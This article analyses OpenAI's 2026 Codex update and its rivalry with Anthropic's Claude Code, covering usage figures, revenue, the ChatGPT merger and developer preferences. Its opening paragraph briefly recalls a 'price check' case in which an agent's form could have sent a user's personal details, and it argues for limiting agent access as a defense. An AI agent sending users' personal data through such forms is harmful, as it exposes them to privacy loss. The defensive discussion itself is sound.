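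Approval is therefore a poor main defense for routine work. It is more useful for a few rare actions that are hard to undo, such as paying, publishing or deleting, because the user has a reason to stop and read. For everything else, limiting what Codex can reach is safer. In the price check, the developer could have used a browser with no saved details, and the form would have had no personal details to send.

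## Competition with Claude Code

OpenAI announced the April update without mentioning Anthropic or its coding agent, Claude Code, but journalists compared the two products. The headline of Slashdot's *OpenAI's Big Codex Update Is a Direct Shot At Claude Code* came from The Verge, and The Decoder's *OpenAI turns Codex into an always-on coding agent that watches your screen* describes the update as taking "direct aim" at Claude Code. Most businesses saw Claude Code as the leader at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI ratchets up Codex’s agentic capabilities to rival Claude Code* (2026). heise's *OpenAI counters Anthropic with major Codex update* notes that Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

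### What OpenAI told its staff

OpenAI's managers had been more direct inside the company. In March 2026, Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. She warned them not to be distracted by "side quests". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* adds that she wanted to win back software developers and business customers, and said the company was acting "as if it's a code red".

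Both articles rely on The Wall Street Journal. Daring Fireball's *Shocking No One, Fidji Simo, Would-Be Usurper, Is Out at OpenAI* (2026) quotes a July Journal report that OpenAI had turned abruptly to coding tools for businesses after falling behind Anthropic. OpenAI dropped its video generator, Sora, as part of this change.

Journalists therefore had good reason to see the update as a response to Anthropic, but work on parts of it began before Simo's speech. OpenAI had bought the company behind Sky, whose team built computer use for Codex, about five months earlier.

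OpenAI's Codex lead, Thibault Sottiaux, also had a reason unrelated to competition for taking Codex beyond programming. Code can operate other software, so an agent that writes code can also analyze a spreadsheet or build a financial model from scattered documents. He said that with a good enough sandbox, this could bring coding agents to "billions of users". Fortune (2026), which published his comments in March, called the strategy similar to Anthropic's.

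The rivalry was already obvious when OpenAI released the Codex app in February. A reporter on the press call said Claude Code was having its "ChatGPT moment", according to Sources' *OpenAI takes aim at Anthropic's coding mojo*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had mostly stopped joining such calls, joined this one and called the app the most loved product OpenAI had ever had internally.

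### The products in mid-April 2026

Anthropic offered two agents for work on a computer, Claude Code mainly for programmers and Cowork for people who don't write software. Cowork came out in January 2026, shortly before the Codex app (Fortune, 2026).

| | Codex on April 16, 2026 | Claude Code and Cowork on the same date |
|---|---|---|
| Operating apps on the user's computer | New, on macOS only | In both products since March |
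| Directing that work while away from the computer | Not from a phone until May 14 | Since March |
| Use by people who don't program | In the same app that developers use | In Cowork, since January |
| Latest model | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7, released that day |

Anthropic introduced computer use well before OpenAI. According to heise, it launched the ability in October 2024 and added it to Cowork and Claude Code in March 2026. OpenAI had already built computer use into Operator and ChatGPT agent, but it added the ability to Codex about a month after Anthropic added it to Claude Code.

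SiliconANGLE wrote that some of the new Codex features seemed to mimic recent additions to Claude Code, such as remote control of the user's computer. The April update only partly matched that feature, because Codex could work on the Mac by itself but users couldn't direct it from a phone until four weeks later.

Codex's main advantage was that several agents could work in the background while the user did something else. According to heise, OpenAI emphasized this most, along with the ability to continue a task over a long period. Weinstein said that every earlier implementation of computer use he had seen took over the whole computer, which presumably includes Anthropic's. He works for OpenAI and so isn't neutral, but MacStories also considered Codex's computer use the best available.

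It is harder to say which company had the other features first. heise reported that Anthropic already combined similar functions in its Claude app, but did not address memory, the browser and scheduling individually. OpenAI's plugin packages relied partly on MCP, Anthropic's standard.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differed on how many products people need. Vaughan (2026), in *OpenAI's Superapp Pivot*, quotes OpenAI's Embiricos on the plan to combine Codex and ChatGPT: "No modes for us. That is the goal." Users would get an agent's abilities without having to choose between coding and other work. Vaughan contrasts this with Cowork, where Anthropic hides the coding behind a separate interface.

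Prices are difficult to compare because heavy users of an agent can consume far more computing power than light ones. On the day of the update, OpenAI introduced a pay-as-you-go option for Business and Enterprise customers who wanted to try Codex or needed it only occasionally, according to SiliconANGLE. Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). A fair comparison would require the cost of completing the same job in Codex and Claude Code.

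### How many people use Codex

OpenAI has announced new totals for Codex often enough to show its growth during 2026, but it changed what it was counting in July.

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | About 600,000 | Codex users |
| Early March | 1.6 million | Codex users |
| Early April | More than 3 million | Developers using Codex |
| April 21 | More than 4 million | Developers using Codex |
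| June 2 | More than 5 million | Codex users |
| July 9 | More than 5 million | Codex users |
| July 21 | More than 10 million | Users of Codex or ChatGPT Work |
| September 29 | More than 35 million | Users of Codex or ChatGPT Work |

The April figures, from OpenAI's *Scaling Codex to enterprises worldwide* (2026), cover every form of Codex, including the command-line tool and the editor extension. In its April 16 announcement, OpenAI invited people who used Codex in a terminal or editor to try it elsewhere. The 3 million therefore included people who had never opened the desktop app and couldn't yet have used its new features.

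By June, "knowledge workers" made up about 20% of Codex users, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). This is consistent with OpenAI's July statement that more than 1 million people used Codex for work outside software development.

The largest break in the series came on July 9, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work and began counting its users together with Codex users. The 10 million reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) is a total for both products. The 35 million that OpenAI announced at DevDay, its annual developer conference, is also a combined total, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) ("OpenAI announces more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users").

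Someone who asks ChatGPT Work for a slide deck may never write code, so the later totals are a poor measure of the number of programmers. They are also small compared with ChatGPT's audience. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If 3% of them tried ChatGPT Work in a given week, that alone would be 36 million people.

The July milestones were even vaguer. 凤凰网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) ("A million new users a day") criticizes OpenAI for announcing totals of "active users" without saying what period they covered or what counted as active use. It was also unclear how many were existing ChatGPT users who had triggered the new agent for the first time.

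All these totals come from OpenAI, which had an interest in publishing them. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) argues that OpenAI released its June report to win back attention from Claude, especially Cowork. The analysts still considered the report's main finding credible, because their own contacts also said that Codex was widely used and that its audience was broadening.

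*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage records, provides the most detailed data. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users managed at least three agents at once at some point each week, and 26.6% used skills. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold.

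These findings suggest that people were giving Codex larger jobs, although the study relies on estimates of how long each job would take and doesn't show how many succeeded. OpenAI employed some of the researchers and paid others as contractors. Constantin (2026) also cautions that every figure in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* comes from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's revenue

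Anthropic's most reliable figures are for company-wide revenue. It published them on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before selling shares to the public. Press reports give later figures as a "run rate", which is roughly what the company would earn in a year if its recent sales continued.

| Anthropic as a whole | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
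| Revenue, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | The company's filing |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | The company's filing |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | About $9 billion | Press reports |
| Run rate, May 2026 | $47 billion | Press reports |
| Run rate, end of July 2026 | More than $65 billion | Press reports |

The run rates come from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. They are much higher than the half-year revenue because sales were rising quickly. A run rate of $65 billion is about $5.4 billion a month, compared with an average of $2.7 billion a month in the first half.

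Franzen's summary of the filing gives no separate figure for Claude Code. The product probably accounts for a large part of the $16.3 billion total, since Quartz attributes Anthropic's strong position among developers and businesses largely to Claude Code and Cowork. But Anthropic also sells access to its models to companies that build their own products, so not all of that income comes from Claude Code.

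There is no good way to compare OpenAI's 35 million weekly users with Anthropic's $65 billion in revenue. A weekly user may be on a free plan, and The Next Web points out that OpenAI's figure isn't a count of paying seats. Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated among large customers. By the end of September, more than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous 12 months, and about 250 had each brought in at least $10 million.

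Both businesses were growing. Anthropic's run rate rose about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and July, and by June Codex had about eight times as many users as at the start of the year. If many customers were leaving Claude Code for Codex, Anthropic more than made up for the lost revenue by gaining other customers or selling more to those who stayed.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but expects it to have picked up again in the fourth. The slowdown came just as use of OpenAI's agents was rising sharply. That rise may have caused part of the slowdown, but no company sustains such rapid revenue growth for long.

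### Did the April update cause the growth?

The update probably helped Codex grow, but the timing doesn't suggest that it was the main cause. Codex's weekly users had already almost doubled in the month before the release, from 1.6 million in early March to more than 3 million in early April. Codex gained about 1 million more in the two weeks to April 21, but only the last five days of that period came after the update. The next million took six weeks. On July 9, more than five weeks after Codex passed 5 million, OpenAI still gave the total as "more than 5 million".

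OpenAI announces user numbers at round thresholds, so these intervals are imprecise, but growth still looks slower after the update than before it. If computer use and memory had attracted most of the new users, growth should have been faster in May than in March.

虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026) ("Codex grows from 600,000 to 5 million weekly users in five months") attributes the growth to a series of changes. In February, OpenAI released the desktop app and GPT-5.3-Codex, a model the article describes as level with Claude Opus 4.6 on a general intelligence index and more than 10% ahead on core coding tests. The April update made Codex useful for more office work. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within days, then added phone access in May and plugins for particular office jobs in June. The article also mentions Codex's lower costs and OpenAI's offers of free usage.

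That account is plausible, but it can't separate the update's effects from those of other changes. The effect of GPT-5.5 is especially hard to separate because the model arrived so soon after the update and improved every form of Codex, including those the April features didn't reach.

Anthropic's usage limits may also have helped Codex. Constellation Research lists OpenAI's ability to provide Codex without restrictions as a factor in its growth. A shortage of computing power may explain Anthropic's tighter limits. According to Franzen, the company says in its filing that it has at times wanted more computing power than cloud providers were willing to supply. Developers who reach a usage limit halfway through a job have a reason to try another agent, but how many did so is unknown.

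The July growth is easier to explain, although several things happened on the same day. On July 9, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, launched ChatGPT Work and began merging the Codex app into ChatGPT. Three days later, it announced 6 million active users, and by July 16 it had announced 9 million. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI marked the milestones with gifts of usage:

- At 6 million, it reset everyone's limits and temporarily removed the five-hour usage limit on the Plus, Business and Pro plans.
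- At 7 million, it gave users a reset that they could save for later.
- At 8 million, it reset the limits again and left the five-hour limit off.
- At 9 million, it reset them once more.

Resets explain the increase in usage better than the increase in users. A weekly user total counts each person once, however many tasks they run, so giving existing users more capacity doesn't directly raise it. Resets may bring back people who had run out of capacity, and the publicity can attract new users. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* ("Codex passes 8 million users") that Altman said use of the two agents had grown 2.5 times in a week. The number of users grew by less, so the average user was probably doing more.

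The same article reports that this pushed traffic on OpenAI's servers to about twice the previous peak in the first 48 hours. OpenAI made its models more efficient, which gave each subscriber about 10% more capacity. It also cut the context window from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 after the larger window caused unexpected billing problems, so Codex had to compact long threads sooner.

Anthropic responded within hours of OpenAI's announcement of 7 million users by extending a promotional price for Claude Fable 5 and raising Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50%. The competition benefited even developers who used neither company's newest features.

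OpenAI could test the effect of the April update with data it already has. American Mac users got computer use first, followed by Windows users and then Europeans. If computer use brought in many new users, growth should have risen in each group when that group gained access. GPT-5.5 would complicate this comparison much less than a simple before-and-after one, because it improved Codex for all three groups at about the same time.

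### The merger into ChatGPT

OpenAI had been preparing the July merger for months. Simo led the early work on a "superapp" built around coding, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took over product decisions when she went on medical leave in early April. He told staff in a memo, quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI consolidates product teams around all-in-one AI experiences*, that the company was combining its product work to focus on an "agentic future".

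Evidence from inside OpenAI supported the idea. Johnston and colleagues found that almost all of its employees used Codex, and that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for their work. If people in finance and sales were using a coding agent for ordinary tasks, it made sense to put it where other office workers would find it. But OpenAI's employees aren't typical customers, because they can easily ask the people who built the product for help.

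In the merged app, OpenAI let developers make Codex the default view and keep the Codex logo as the app icon. Developers kept their projects and gained features such as editing code directly in a diff and using several repositories in one project.

OpenAI renamed the Codex app ChatGPT and the existing ChatGPT desktop app ChatGPT Classic. The new names were inconvenient for people who had both apps installed.

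Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* called the merger confusing, and 凤凰网 described users who didn't know whether to open Codex or ChatGPT Work. OpenAI intended Codex for programming and Work for research, documents and similar jobs. But both could read files, use tools and work for long periods, so users could do many tasks in either. ChatGPT Work also had the same usage structure as Codex, so choosing one over the other wasn't an obvious way to save money.

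OpenAI had promised "no modes", but users of the new app had to choose among Chat, Work and Codex before starting. MacStories had wondered in April how much a single app could hold, and the merger made that question more pressing. But developers could mostly ignore the other two modes, and many new users would never have installed an app called Codex. The complaints in these articles are about confusion, and neither article includes data on how many people stopped using Codex because of it.

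### What developers prefer

Palazzolo reports in *The Unintended Consequences of Codex's Comeback* that many developers began moving to Codex from the more popular Claude Code during Codex's recovery. They told her that OpenAI had improved its models and the Codex app for long and complex tasks. Her reporting doesn't show what share of Claude Code's users left, or how many developers switched from Codex to Claude Code.

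In a rare direct comparison, 虎嗅网 reported that Codex had fewer than 1 million weekly users in the first quarter, less than a quarter of Claude Code's total. That user count conflicts with the 1.6 million reported in early March, so the ratio may describe only the start of the quarter. According to the article, Anthropic was still ahead in June in its reputation among developers and in the controls it offered to companies.

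Individual developers often prefer different products for different jobs. In February, Fortune quoted Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw. He built it entirely with Codex and thought switching to Codex had roughly doubled his productivity, but he called Anthropic's Claude Opus the "best general-purpose agent" and recommended it for running OpenClaw.

Opinions in July were similar. Platformer collected reactions to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that OpenAI had just put into Codex, from several people who compared it with Anthropic's Claude Fable:

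| Who | Preferred GPT-5.6 Sol for | Preferred Claude Fable for |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell Hashimoto, founder of HashiCorp | Most work, because it was faster and produced better results overall | Narrow debugging and performance problems with a clear measure of success |
| Katie Parrott of the publication Every | Working together with the model | Assignments to hand over completely |

Dylan Field, the head of the design company Figma, thought it was a mistake to compare the two models directly. The business professor Ethan Mollick considered them the only serious choices for demanding work. Platformer's article is generally favorable to OpenAI's model, though its writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

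Parrott's preference is more relevant to the April features. OpenAI had spent months on background work, automations and long-running threads, which are all meant for delegating jobs, but she still gave those jobs to the Anthropic model. She may have been judging the model more than Codex, and she did so within days of the model's release.

These opinions come from prominent people, some of whom had early access to GPT-5.6, so they aren't good evidence of what most developers prefer. But they suggest why Codex and Anthropic could both grow so fast, since a developer who uses both counts as a customer of each.

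### The position in late 2026

OpenAI was under pressure again when DevDay opened on September 29. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026) ("The fullest summary of OpenAI's annual event") described Anthropic as the company with the momentum. Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* took a similar view.

OpenAI answered with more than 20 announcements. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) ("A record of OpenAI's annual event"), those for Codex included:

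- A Linux version of the desktop app.
- Cloud tasks that users can continue on a phone, in a browser or on a desktop computer, and that keep running when the laptop is closed.
- A redesigned command-line tool with voice control and a view for managing agents.
- The release as open source of the harness behind Codex, ChatGPT Work and Dots, OpenAI's new always-on personal agents.
- Codex Security Cloud, which continuously scans code for vulnerabilities and prepares tested fixes.

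Several of these had little to do with new abilities. Users had long asked for Linux support and projects that span several folders, and Altman opened the event by checking them off on a screen full of users' posts. Dots are closer to the April update's idea of an agent that keeps working by itself. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, so it doesn't need the user's Mac.

OpenAI also competed on price. It introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as nearly as capable as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the cost, and a $500 plan with 25 times the usage of Plus. The plan includes Ultrafast, which runs GPT-6 Astra up to eight times as fast for six times the standard price. According to the headline of the more critical 凤凰网 article, however, OpenAI had halved usage limits.

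GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. OpenAI's model leads on Agents' Last Exam, but that is only one test. The earlier reactions to Sol and Fable suggest that developers may still split their work between the two companies' models.

The products have also become more alike. OpenAI has added a separate mode for people who don't program, as Anthropic did with Cowork, and developers can direct both companies' agents remotely. In its October filing, Anthropic described a future in which millions of Claude agents work independently on tasks lasting weeks. OpenAI's April promise that Codex would schedule its own work was a smaller version of the same idea.
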